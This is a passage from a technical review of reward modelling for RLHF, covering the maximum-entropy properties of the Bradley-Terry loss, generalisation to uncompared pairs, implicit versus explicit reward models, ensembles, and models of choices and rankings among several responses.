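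Hong and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 8B on about 80,000 comparisons from Skywork, a public preference data set, and tested it on RM-Bench. Accuracy on the benchmark's hard pairs, where the differences are subtle, rose from 47.8 per cent without the penalty to 52.1 at a strength of 0.001 and 55.7 at 0.01. Accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4 to 85.0 and 81.9, while overall accuracy stayed at about 70 per cent. The researchers consider this trade-off worthwhile because the benchmark's creators found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a policy performs after training. However, the model without the penalty was Skywork's own published version, so other differences in training could also have contributed.

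### From better rewards to better policies

Hong and colleagues used their reward models to train policies with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. ArmoRM's score for the policy stopped improving halfway through training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the sum-to-zero model.

The paper repeats the comparison with the 8B reward models and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where GPT-4 judges the responses. The length-adjusted win rate was 8.41 per cent with the ordinary reward model and 9.02 per cent with the sum-to-zero model. The paper's headline gain of 7 per cent is the relative increase, and the absolute difference is 0.61 percentage points. Average response length changed much more, falling from 2,180 to 1,337.

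Both policies were trained with a KL coefficient of 0.05. If the two reward models had different scales, the same coefficient imposed a different effective penalty on each policy, which alone could have changed the policies. A fair test would first divide each model's rewards by a temperature fitted on held-out comparisons. With the overall scale corrected, any remaining difference in loss or policy quality would come from what the models had learned about the responses.

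The labels also limit the conclusions. ArmoRM gives each response a fixed score, so a given pair always gets the same label, and no finite difference in reward can match a disagreement rate of zero. Kendall's τ and accuracy depend only on the order of the responses. These experiments can therefore show that a training method improves the ranking of new responses, but not that it makes a model's confidence match human disagreement. Testing that would require comparing label smoothing, penalties and early stopping on held-out human labels, measuring both loss and calibration error before and after temperature scaling.

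## What does a reward model predict for pairs that were never compared?

A reward model still predicts a probability, often a confident one, for two responses that labellers never compared. The maximum-entropy property does not apply to such pairs, so the prediction depends on the model's initial weights and on which features the two responses share with the training data.

### Two groups with no comparison between them

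Suppose labellers preferred response A to B and response C to D for the same prompt, but never compared A or B with C or D. Each response has its own reward, and gradient descent starts with all four at zero.

As in the single-pair update, the rewards of A and B always sum to zero, and so do those of C and D. More generally, a set of responses is a connected group if chains of comparisons link them all, regardless of which response won each comparison. Each training step changes rewards within only one group and leaves their total unchanged, so the group's mean reward stays at its initial value.

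Under gradient flow, the rewards reach 2 for A and C and −2 for B and D after about 29 units of time. The model then gives A an even chance against C, and B an even chance against D. But it predicts that C beats B with probability 0.98, the same probability it gives to A beating B, which it was trained on. The two probabilities stay equal as training continues, and by time 10,000 both are 0.99995.

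Maximising entropy without constraining the four cross-group pairs would give each a probability of 0.5, for a total entropy of 2.77 nats. The model's four predictions total 1.57 nats. No Bradley-Terry model can reach 2.77 once it separates A from B, because C would need the same reward as both. The reward differences A − C and C − B always sum to A − B, which is 4 here, so at least one of them is 2 or more. Wherever C's reward lies, the model therefore predicts a winner with probability at least 0.88 for at least one of these two pairs, neither of which was compared.

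The data also don't determine the offset between the groups. Adding 4 to the rewards of C and D doesn't change the loss, but C then beats A with probability 0.98 and the total entropy across the groups falls to 0.88. Gradient descent preserves each group's mean reward, whether or not this maximises the entropy. It does here because the groups are symmetric, but it doesn't for a fifth response, E, that labellers compared with nothing. E's reward stays at zero, so the model gives it a 0.12 chance against A and a 0.88 chance against B, with a total entropy of 0.73. Giving E the same reward as A would change these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.98 and raise the total entropy to 0.78.

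If a labeller now prefers B to C, the results form a chain of wins from A to D, and further training lowers the predicted probability that C beats B from 0.98 towards zero.

Gradient descent conserves the mean, but Adam can change it because its step sizes depend little on the size of each slope. Suppose A beats both B and C, all three rewards start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. Adam's first step on both comparisons raises A by 0.1 and lowers B and C by 0.1 each, so the mean drops to −0.033. A penalty on the size of the rewards pulls each group's mean to zero from any starting point.

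### Directions that the comparisons leave out

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each gradient step adds a multiple of a training pair's difference vector to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore remain a combination of these vectors and have no component in any direction orthogonal to all of them. For example, if the two responses in every training pair have the same number of code blocks, the weight on that number stays at zero. When two new responses differ only in their number of code blocks, the model gives each a probability of 0.5 of being preferred.

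The two-group example follows the same rule. With one feature per response, the comparisons have the difference vectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). The direction that raises C and D relative to A and B is (−1, −1, 1, 1), which is at right angles to both difference vectors. The vector for C against B is half the sum of these three vectors, so its gap is half the sum of their gaps, (4 + 4 + 0)/2 = 4.

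Most new pairs are mixtures of this kind. Suppose the only training comparison favours a response that is 100 words longer and has one more list. Gradient descent gives the two features equal weights, so when the training gap reaches 4, the reward rises by 2 per 100 words and 2 per list. A new pair that differs only by 100 words gets a gap of 2 and a probability of 0.88. If the difference is 300 words, the gap is 6 and the probability is 0.998. This is higher than for the training pair, although we can't tell from the data whether the labeller cared about length at all. With a linear reward, the predicted probability moves closer to 0 or 1 as the same kind of difference between responses grows, even when the responses become unlike anything in the data.

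The zero weights also depend on initialising the reward layer at zero. If it starts from random values, the weights keep their initial values in directions the comparisons don't cover, so predictions there are arbitrary. Adam doesn't change the weight of a feature that never differs within a compared pair, because its gradient is always zero. But it can change the weights in uncovered directions that combine several features, which gradient descent would not.

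### Connectivity

The paper by Pukdee and colleagues that expresses the logistic loss as a KL divergence averaged over compared pairs also defines connectivity, a measure of how well a set of comparisons constrains the reward function. Connectivity is the lowest value that a certain ratio can take for any two reward functions in the model class. The numerator is the average squared difference between their reward gaps on the compared pairs. The denominator is how much the two functions differ over the responses of interest, measured as the variance of their difference within a prompt, averaged over prompts. If connectivity is zero, two reward functions can agree on every compared pair and still disagree elsewhere.

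When the model has a separate reward for each of m equally important responses, the connectivity is m times the Fiedler value of the comparison graph. The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from how often each pair is compared. It is zero when the graph is disconnected, so the connectivity is zero in the two-group example. If one comparison in a hundred pairs B with C and the rest are split equally between the original two pairs, the connectivity is 0.04. It is 0.78 if each of these three pairs gets a third of the comparisons, and 2.67 if all six possible pairs are compared equally often.

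For a linear reward, connectivity is the lowest ratio, across all directions in feature space, of the variation in the training pairs to the variation in the test pairs. If the features are the 4,096 activations of Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 4,096 comparisons always leave some direction in which the training pairs don't vary. A richer model class can't raise the connectivity, because it only adds more functions that might agree on the data and differ elsewhere. So if connectivity is low for a linear reward, it is also low for a full network.

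The paper's main bound assumes that preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards and that the model class contains the true reward. Under these assumptions, the expected squared error of the reward gaps on test pairs is at most a constant times a complexity term divided by the connectivity. The complexity term shrinks with more comparisons. An error reverses the order of two responses only if it exceeds their true reward gap. The bound covers every reward function that minimises the loss, so it ignores which one the optimiser selects. At zero connectivity the bound is infinite, even though gradient descent from zero still selects a definite offset, which may be sensible.

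Simulations with 16 items kept the true reward fixed and varied the source of the rejected responses. Connectivity was about 3.3 when rejected responses were sampled uniformly, 0.03 when they came almost entirely from the worst items, and 0.006 when they came almost entirely from the best. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low and not always good when it was high.

They also trained linear reward layers on a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets, and tested them all on prompts from UltraFeedback:

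| Training data | Learned reward gap | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2 |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good generalisation needs both large gaps and high connectivity. The table is compatible with this, but four data sets are too few to separate the two factors. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF but slightly higher accuracy, and UltraFeedback has the advantage of matching the test prompts. If the gaps are in log-odds, the units of the logistic loss, a typical predicted probability is above 0.9998, yet the models order between 18 and 26 per cent of the test pairs wrongly.

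### Fitting ratings instead of comparisons

Some developers have a numerical score for each response, from a human rater or another model, and can choose whether to turn the scores into pairs. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare fitting the scores directly with fitting the differences between scores for the same prompt, using squared error in both cases. They assume that each score is the sum of a part the model can learn and an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt. A rater who is more lenient on some prompts would produce such a term.

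Taking differences cancels the prompt term, but a direct fit has to account for it and may distort the rewards as a result. The paper constructs a problem in which the direct fit fails for this reason, while the pairwise fit picks the best response with probability approaching 1 as the number of prompts grows.

Pairs carry no information about features that never differ between responses to the same prompt, and little about features that rarely do. In one of the paper's examples, a response scores w without a feature and 2w with it. Every scored response helps to estimate w, but if 1 per cent of responses have the feature, only about 2 per cent of random pairs differ in it. The direct fit is then more efficient, provided the assumed relation between the two scores is correct. For linear rewards, neither method is always better.

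Lee and colleagues also ran a test with 1,000 prompts and 1,000 responses to each from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored separately by three existing reward models. They trained linear rewards on frozen hidden states and measured regret, the amount by which the chosen response falls short of the best one. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, the pairwise fit had lower average regret for all three sources of scores. At 512 responses, its average regret was 9.7 to 24.0 per cent lower. Human preference data sets rarely have more than a handful of responses per prompt, so this advantage may not apply to them. The experiments also don't test overconfidence, because squared error sets a finite target for every gap. Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley-Terry loss to future work.

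### How a pretrained network carries confidence to new responses

In a pretrained network, two new responses almost always differ in some direction that the training comparisons have touched. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, calculate how one training step changes the reward of a response outside the training data. If the hidden states are fixed and only the linear reward layer learns, the change is

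step size × (1 − σ(z)) × h · (h₊ − h₋)

where z is the reward gap of the training pair, h₊ and h₋ are the hidden states of its preferred and rejected responses, and h is the hidden state of the new response. The new response gains reward if its hidden state aligns better with the preferred response than with the rejected one.

Training on a single pair changes the reward gap between two new responses in proportion to the inner product of the two pairs' difference vectors. If the vectors have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the new pair's gap grows half as fast as the training pair's. When the training gap has grown from 0 to 4, the new gap has grown by 2, which raises the predicted preference probability from 0.5 to 0.88 if the new gap also started at 0.

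The formula also shows that shared features break the conservation of the mean, because the step changes the sum of the two training rewards in proportion to |h₊|² − |h₋|². The sum therefore changes unless the two hidden states have the same length. When the whole network trains, the hidden states also change, which adds further terms to the formula.

Razin and colleagues use this analysis to explain why implicit reward models tend to rank new responses less accurately than explicit ones, even when both use the same comparisons, logistic loss and initial language model. An explicit reward model has a linear reward layer. An implicit one, the kind trained by direct preference optimisation, is a language model whose reward for a response is β times the log ratio of the response's probability under that model to its probability under the reference policy.

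The paper's main theorem covers responses that are one token long (a token is a word or part of a word) and assumes fixed hidden states. The last layer of a language model has one row of weights per token, and training on a comparison changes only the rows of the two tokens compared. The reward gap between two tokens that never appear in the training data therefore stays at its starting value, which is zero because the trained model and the reference policy start out identical. As a result, the implicit model gives every such pair a probability of 0.5. The explicit model follows the maximum-margin direction in the hidden states, and eventually orders correctly every new pair that this direction orders correctly.

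For pairs that were never compared, the implicit model predicts even odds, which is the maximum-entropy prediction, and its ranking of them is worthless. The explicit model predicts a definite preference for these pairs, which helps whenever its hidden states reflect what the responses mean. Even odds are the better prediction only if the hidden states are misleading.

With longer responses, implicit models can rank pairs in the wrong order, which is worse than giving no preference. In a controlled test, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ordered the original responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still ordered every pair correctly, but the implicit models did so only about 2 per cent of the time. Different words that fit the same place in a sentence share a fixed total probability, so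 raising the reward of one phrasing can lower that of another with the same meaning.

Razin and colleagues then trained both kinds from six language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The changes of wording include paraphrases and translations for the models trained on UltraFeedback, and a different set of mathematics problems for those trained on RewardMATH.

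| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | Changed wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| | Changed wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The results for changed wording fit the theory well. The theory does not predict the implicit models' ten-point lead on mathematics and code, and the paper leaves the reason open. Explicit models trained on mathematics were no better than chance on chat and code, so features that are useful in one domain may not be useful in another. The paper also reports larger reward gaps for explicit models, but it divides the gaps by the spread of rewards on each test set, so they can't show whether a model becomes less confident on unfamiliar material, where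 its accuracy falls.

A competing explanation for the weakness of implicit models is that they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These routes are much easier to check than to find. The implicit models recognised the correct route in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit models, but could not produce any correct routes themselves.

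### Agreement on test data and disagreement elsewhere

If predictions for unfamiliar pairs depend on the features and the starting point, reward models that differ only in these should agree on pairs similar to their training data and disagree more on pairs unlike it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which affects the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same reward data, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

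The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For the largest size, with 3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 71.4 per cent on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2 per cent on helpfulness, with standard deviations below one percentage point. But when picking the best of 16 new responses, two models with different pretraining seeds made different choices more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Random picks would differ 94 per cent of the time. Models also gave noticeably lower rewards to a response picked by a model with a different pretraining seed than to one picked by a model with the same pretraining seed. Disagreement increased further during reinforcement learning, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

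This is good evidence that comparisons leave much of the reward function undetermined, and that pretraining fills in a large part of it. Accuracy on held-out pairs can't reveal the differences, because those pairs come from the same source as the training data.

Averaging several reward models is one way to handle their disagreement. If five models give a new pair gaps of 4, 4, 0, −4 and −4, the average gap is zero and the prediction is 0.5. Each model can add its own constant to the rewards for every response to a prompt, so Eisenstein and colleagues first made the rewards comparable by penalising the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair.

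Averaging helped most when the models came from different pretraining runs. When such an ensemble chose summaries from a set of samples, its choices beat the initial policy's summaries in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3 per cent for a single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may share some of the other models' errors. Judging the results of reinforcement learning with a separately trained language model instead revealed more cases in which further training made the policy worse.

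Disagreement between an ensemble's members can't reveal uncertainty when they all extrapolate in the same way. In the helpfulness data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, so the comparisons showed no clear preference for lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists, and the same happened with three of its five members. In the summary data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but the trained policy's summaries doubled in length. Even a small weight on length can cause this, because the reward keeps rising with every added word. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where reinforcement learning tends to take the policy.

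## Does the entropy argument extend to choices and rankings among many options?

The maximum-entropy result holds unchanged when labellers pick one response from several, and with small changes when their labels include ties or degrees of preference. For full rankings, it holds only in part. The Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly picking the best remaining response, maximises the entropy of each pick but not of the whole ranking. Models that maximise the entropy of the whole ranking are harder to fit.

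### One choice from K responses

Suppose a labeller sees K responses with rewards r₁ to r_K and picks the best. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

P(response k is picked) = exp(r_k) / Σ exp(r_j)

where the sum runs over all K responses. Machine learning researchers call this formula the softmax. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the matching loss, which is minus the log of the probability of the response that the labeller picked, or log Σ exp(r_j) − r_k. With two responses it is the logistic loss.

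The entropy identity for this loss is

log Σ exp(r_k) = max over p of [p·r + H(p)]

Here p is any distribution over the K responses, p·r is the sum of p_k r_k, and H(p) is the entropy. To prove it, let Z = Σ exp(r_k) and let q be the softmax distribution, so that r_k = log q_k + log Z. Substituting this into the bracket gives

p·r + H(p) = log Z − KL(p ‖ q)

The divergence is never negative and is zero only at p = q, so the maximum is log Z and the softmax probabilities attain it. For K = 2, subtracting r₂ from both sides gives the identity for a single comparison.

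For example, three responses might have rewards of log 4, log 2 and 0. With equal probabilities, the expected reward plus entropy is 0.693 + 1.099 = 1.792. With certainty about the best response, it is 1.386. With the softmax probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, it is 0.990 + 0.956 = 1.946, which is log 7.

The step from one label to a data set also works as before. Replacing each log-sum-exp by its maximum and collecting the terms in each reward leads to

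lowest total loss = highest summed entropy, given that each response's expected number of picks equals its observed number

The sets of responses can overlap and differ in size. Hamilton and colleagues explain why such results recur. The Bradley-Terry model is an exponential family, so its log-probability is linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. In any such family, the maximum-likelihood fit is the highest-entropy distribution that reproduces certain observed totals.

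If every labeller chooses from the same set of responses, the totals alone determine the fitted distribution, so entropy has no effect. For example, when 100 people split 50, 30 and 20 among three responses, only one distribution matches those totals, and the model reproduces it. Entropy affects the fit only when the sets differ, because the model then has to fit picks from different sets together.

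### Ties and graded preferences

Labellers comparing two responses can sometimes call a tie, or say that one is much better or only slightly better. Hamilton and Firth (2021), in *Retrodictive Modelling of Modern Rugby Union*, derive a maximum-entropy model for any finite list of outcomes. Rugby leagues award points for draws and narrow defeats as well as wins, so the model constrains each team's expected points to equal its actual points.

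Maximising the summed entropy with one Lagrange multiplier per team makes the log-probability of each outcome linear in the points. In terms of rewards, the probability that response i gets a points and response j gets b is

P(a, b) ∝ exp(a r_i + b r_j)

The Bradley-Terry model is the case where the only outcomes are 1–0 and 0–1.

Suppose a win is worth one point and a tie gives each response half a point. The model then predicts that two responses with equal rewards will tie one time in three. That is the most uncertain prediction over three outcomes, but labellers may choose ties far more or far less often. Different records can also give the same total. Against B, A gets 6.5 points from five wins, three ties and two losses, or from six wins, one tie and three losses. The model gives the same probabilities in both cases, about 0.49 for a win, 0.31 for a tie and 0.19 for a loss.

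A further constraint fixes this by requiring the expected number of ties in the whole data set to equal the observed number. Its Lagrange multiplier becomes a factor, shared by all pairs, on the weight of a tie, which gives the model Davidson proposed in 1970. Fang and colleagues list it beside an older model by Rao and Kupper, in which a tie occurs when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. The Rao-Kupper model does not maximise entropy under these constraints, because its log-odds of a win against a loss do not add along a chain of responses.

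Graded labels can keep reward gaps finite where plain ones cannot. Suppose "much better" is worth 3–0 and "slightly better" is worth 2–1. The four possible outcomes for A against B then have weights s³, s², s and 1, where s is the exponential of the reward gap. If the only label says A is slightly better, A's expected points must equal 2, so s³ = s + 2. The gap is then 0.42, and the model gives a 70 per cent chance that another label would favour A. A single plain win or "much better" for A would instead push the gap to infinity, because B would get no points. Hamilton and Firth see a similar benefit in rugby's bonus points, which can separate teams that have won all their matches.

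This approach requires an assumption about how many points each grade is worth. With these points, two equally good responses would be labelled "much better" one way or the other half the time, which is implausible for real labellers. A constraint on the number of slight preferences corrects the overall rate, just as the tie constraint does. The entropy argument doesn't determine whether "much better" should be worth 3–0 or 10–0.

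One of Hamilton and Firth's formulas applies to the bonus point that rugby teams earn for scoring enough tries. Unlike the win in an ordinary comparison, this point can go to both teams, one team or neither. The weights are τ_b exp(r_i + r_j) if both earn it, exp(r_i) or exp(r_j) if only one does, and τ_z if neither does. The factors τ_b and τ_z come from constraints on how often "both" and "neither" occur.

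The same structure fits a labeller who can answer that both responses are good, only one is, or neither is. Adding a constant to the rewards for one prompt would then make "both good" more likely on that prompt. Because all prompts share τ_b and τ_z, only one constant remains undetermined for the whole data set, instead of one per prompt. Such labels would therefore show whether a reward of 4 on one prompt is better than a reward of 2 on another.

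### Plackett-Luce, pick by pick

A ranking contains more information than a single choice. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each pick follows the softmax. A response's strength is the exponential of its reward. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.381.

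The loss for a ranking is the sum of the losses for its picks, so the K-option result applies to each pick. A Plackett-Luce fit has the highest total entropy over all the picks in the data, given the responses still available at each one. The constraint is again that each response's expected number of picks must equal its observed number. In a full ranking, labellers pick every response except the last, so a response's observed number is the number of rankings in which it did not come last.

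That constraint can have odd effects. Suppose six labellers rank three responses A, B, C and four rank them C, B, A. Counting first and second picks, A is picked 6 times, B 10 times and C 4 times. Strengths of 2, 2 and 1 satisfy the constraint exactly. For A, the ten first picks contribute 10 × 2/5 = 4 expected picks, and the four later choices between A and B contribute 4 × 1/2 = 2. Because B never came last, the fitted model gives it the same strength as A and a 40 per cent chance of coming first, although no labeller put B first and six out of ten preferred A to B.

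Splitting the same ten rankings into thirty pairwise comparisons gives a different answer. A wins 12 comparisons, B wins 10 and C wins 8, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts A above B and B above C, with a score gap of 0.27 between each adjacent pair. Both fits maximise a sum of entropies, but they match different totals.

### The entropy of a whole ranking

Pick-by-pick entropy is conditional on the remaining responses at every stage. One can instead treat the whole ranking as a single outcome, with K! possibilities, and find the distribution over rankings with the highest entropy. That distribution depends on which averages it has to match.

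The closest relative of the win-total constraint is to fix each response's mean rank. A response's rank is one plus the number of responses above it, so its mean rank determines its expected number of pairwise wins and vice versa. Maximising entropy under this constraint gives

P(ranking) ∝ exp(Σ r_i × number of responses ranked below i)

This is the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model, which *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (2022) describes as a ranking model induced by paired comparisons. The model generates a ranking by comparing every pair independently with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and starting again if the results contain a cycle.

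A stricter option is to fix how often each response ranks above each of the others. The maximum-entropy distribution then has one factor per pair. This is the model Babington Smith proposed in 1950. It has K(K − 1)/2 parameters and does not generally reduce to one reward per response.

The table below compares the three models, using the Plackett-Luce distribution with strengths 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C as the reference. Its mean ranks are 1.533 for A, 2 for B and 2.467 for C, and its pairwise probabilities are 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 4/5 for A over C. The Babington Smith column matches these pairwise probabilities, and the Mallows-Bradley-Terry column matches only the mean ranks.

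| | Plackett-Luce | Babington Smith | Mallows-Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.377 | 0.369 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.211 | 0.218 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.211 | 0.218 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| A above B | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.662 |
| B above C | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.662 |
| A above C | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
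| Entropy of the ranking | 1.5533 | 1.5601 | 1.5605 |

(Some columns do not sum exactly to 1 because of rounding.)

Plackett-Luce has the lowest entropy of the three, so it does not maximise entropy over whole rankings under either constraint, though the shortfall here is only 0.007 nats.

Despite the name, the probabilities in the Mallows-Bradley-Terry column do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The odds are 1.96 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, so under Bradley-Terry the odds for A over C would be their product, 3.85 to 1, but they are 4.11 to 1. The underlying comparisons do follow Bradley-Terry, but discarding the cycles changes the probabilities.

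The two kinds of model differ in how they treat the first pick. In the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model with three responses, the probability that a response comes first is proportional to its squared strength times the total weight of the orders of the other two. Plackett-Luce leaves out the total weight because its first pick does not depend on how uncertain the rest of the ranking will be. Including it makes the odds of B against C depend on the stage: they are 2.44 to 1 for first place, but 1.70 to 1 for second place once A has come first. Under Plackett-Luce they are 2 to 1 both times. With three responses, a Mallows-Bradley-Terry distribution can have the same odds at every stage only if all the strengths are equal.

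The rewards in this example are evenly spaced, so the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model reduces to an older one, Mallows' φ-model from 1957, in which the probability of a ranking falls exponentially with its distance from a central ranking. Hamilton and colleagues, following McCullagh, show that if distance is measured by squared differences in rank, replacing the central ranking with a list of ratings gives a formula of the same form as Bradley-Terry.

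When rankings are split into pairs, the fit matches the same mean ranks as Mallows-Bradley-Terry but maximises another entropy, the sum of the pairwise entropies, as if each comparison were a separate event. For the mean ranks in the table, the fitted pairwise probabilities are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5, with a summed entropy of 1.7734. The Mallows-Bradley-Terry probabilities give a slightly lower sum, 1.7733, even though that model has the higher entropy over whole rankings.

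Plackett-Luce is easier to compute than the Babington Smith model. *Probabilistic Zero-shot Classification with Semantic Rankings* (2015) notes that the Babington Smith model's normalising constant has no known closed form. Calculating it directly for nine responses means summing one term for each of 362,880 rankings, whereas Plackett-Luce needs eight short sums. With only two responses, picking the best, comparing the pair and ranking them are the same task, so all these models reduce to Bradley-Terry.

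### What pairs cannot reveal about larger choices

The psychologist John Yellott proved that pairwise comparisons alone cannot determine which model describes choices among three or more responses. His theorem concerns a theory of judgement that Thurstone published in 1927. Each option has a fixed value, here its reward, and the labeller perceives that value plus random noise. The noise is independent for each option and always has the same distribution. The labeller picks the option with the highest perceived value.

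If the noise has the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative probability is exp(−e^(−x)), the picks follow the softmax for any number of options. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof of this result, which he credits to Holman and Marley. A Gumbel variable is minus the log of an exponential waiting time Y with rate 1, so the option with the highest r_i − log Y_i is the one with the smallest Y_i / exp(r_i). These ratios are independent waiting times with rates exp(r_i), and the chance that one of them ends first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

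With two options, only the difference between the two noise terms matters. The model is Bradley-Terry exactly when this difference has a logistic distribution. Gumbel noise produces a logistic difference, and so does its mirror image, whose long tail points down instead of up. Yellott also cites a third noise distribution, constructed by Laha, that does the same. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott says nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

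Gumbel noise and its mirror image give the same pairwise probabilities but can give different probabilities when the labeller picks from three options. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, both give pairwise probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5. For a choice among all three, Gumbel noise gives 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143, while mirrored Gumbel noise gives 0.610, 0.286 and 0.105. A developer could not use pairwise comparisons, however many, to tell which of these to expect.

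Yellott proves that if a model of this kind agrees with the softmax for all sets of two and three options, its noise must be Gumbel, apart from a shift and a change of scale.

The proof uses the characteristic function c(t), the average of e^(itX) over the noise X, which breaks the distribution into waves with amplitudes and phases. For the difference between two noise terms, this function is c(t)c(−t). The phases cancel, so pairwise comparisons determine only the amplitudes. With three options, two differences share a noise term, and their joint characteristic function is c(s)c(t)c(−s − t), which retains information about the phases.

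Suppose a second distribution, after any change of scale, gives the same product. If c is never zero, the ratio h of the two characteristic functions satisfies h(s)h(t) = h(s + t). The only admissible solutions are e^(ibt), which only shift the noise by b. The Gumbel distribution's characteristic function is never zero, so the argument applies to it.

Choices among three options do not always identify the noise distribution. *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (Yellott, 1978) constructs two different noise distributions that no experiment with three options can distinguish, contrary to Yellott's earlier conjecture. The two distributions have characteristic functions that are zero over whole intervals. These examples do not affect the result for Gumbel noise. Normal noise is unusual because pairwise choices alone are enough to identify it.

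A reward model's perfect Bradley-Terry fit to comparisons therefore does not justify softmax probabilities over larger sets. Thies and colleagues needed this extension from pairs to larger sets when they converted four rewards into the probability that each response was the best. The entropy result for K options doesn't justify the extension either, because it takes the number of picks from larger sets as data.

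### Ranking from the bottom up

For rankings, mirrored noise describes a labeller who removes the worst response first, then the worst of the rest, each time with probability proportional to exp(−reward). The pairwise probabilities are still Bradley-Terry, but the rankings are not Plackett-Luce. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the ranking B, A, C has probability 0.190, compared with 0.229 under Plackett-Luce, and A comes first with probability 0.610.

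If a labeller picks the best option by the highest perceived value and the worst by the lowest, with the same noise, the two kinds of choice cannot both follow the softmax unless all options are equally likely. Luce found this in 1959, and Yellott calls it a paradox. With Gumbel noise, it arises because picking the lowest value is the same as picking the highest after changing every sign, and the Gumbel distribution is not symmetric. Yellott avoids the problem by reversing only the rewards and leaving the noise unchanged, so the labeller in effect forms a new kind of judgement when looking for the worst option.

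Fitting rankings from the bottom instead of the top can change which responses look equally good. For the ten labellers who ranked A, B, C or C, B, A, fitting from the top made A and B equal and put C below them. Fitting the same rankings from the bottom puts A first and makes B and C equal, because B is never first in the reversed rankings either. The Mallows-Bradley-Terry model avoids this dependence because reversing every ranking and changing the sign of every reward leaves its probabilities unchanged.

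A developer should therefore choose between these models partly by how people rank. Plackett-Luce describes the process reasonably well if labellers pick the best response, then the next best, and so on. If they instead sort the whole list by comparing neighbours, or start by discarding the bad responses, its entropy property applies to a series of choices they didn't make.

### Near-duplicate responses

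The softmax obeys Luce's choice axiom, a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the rest of the set. The axiom is doubtful for responses sampled from a language model, because many of them mean nearly the same thing.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half the population are dog lovers and half are cat lovers, "dog" and "cat" each get half the picks when they are the only options. Adding "feline" should split only the cat lovers, leaving "dog" with half the picks and giving the other two a quarter each. Under IIA, "dog" and "cat" must remain equally likely, so if all three have equal rewards, "dog" gets only a third.

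Maximising entropy does not prevent this error. Suppose 100 people choose between "dog" and "cat" and another 100 choose from all three labels, with the shares just described. The totals are 100 picks for "dog", 75 for "cat" and 25 for "feline". The fitted model gives "dog" a probability of 0.571 against "cat" alone, although people split evenly between them. Among all three options, it gives "dog" 0.429, "cat" 0.321 and "feline" 0.25. The summed entropy, counting each set once, rises from 1.733 for the observed shares to 1.757 for the fitted model, as the theory requires. But the totals omit which set each pick came from, and that information was the evidence that "cat" and "feline" are the same answer.

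Xu and colleagues ran an experiment on real text, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5's responses tended to be concise and GPT-4's more informative. When each training query contained one response from each model and most annotators preferred GPT-4's, the learned reward was correctly higher for GPT-4 on new responses. When each query contained one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the learned reward was higher for GPT-3.5, even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's responses.

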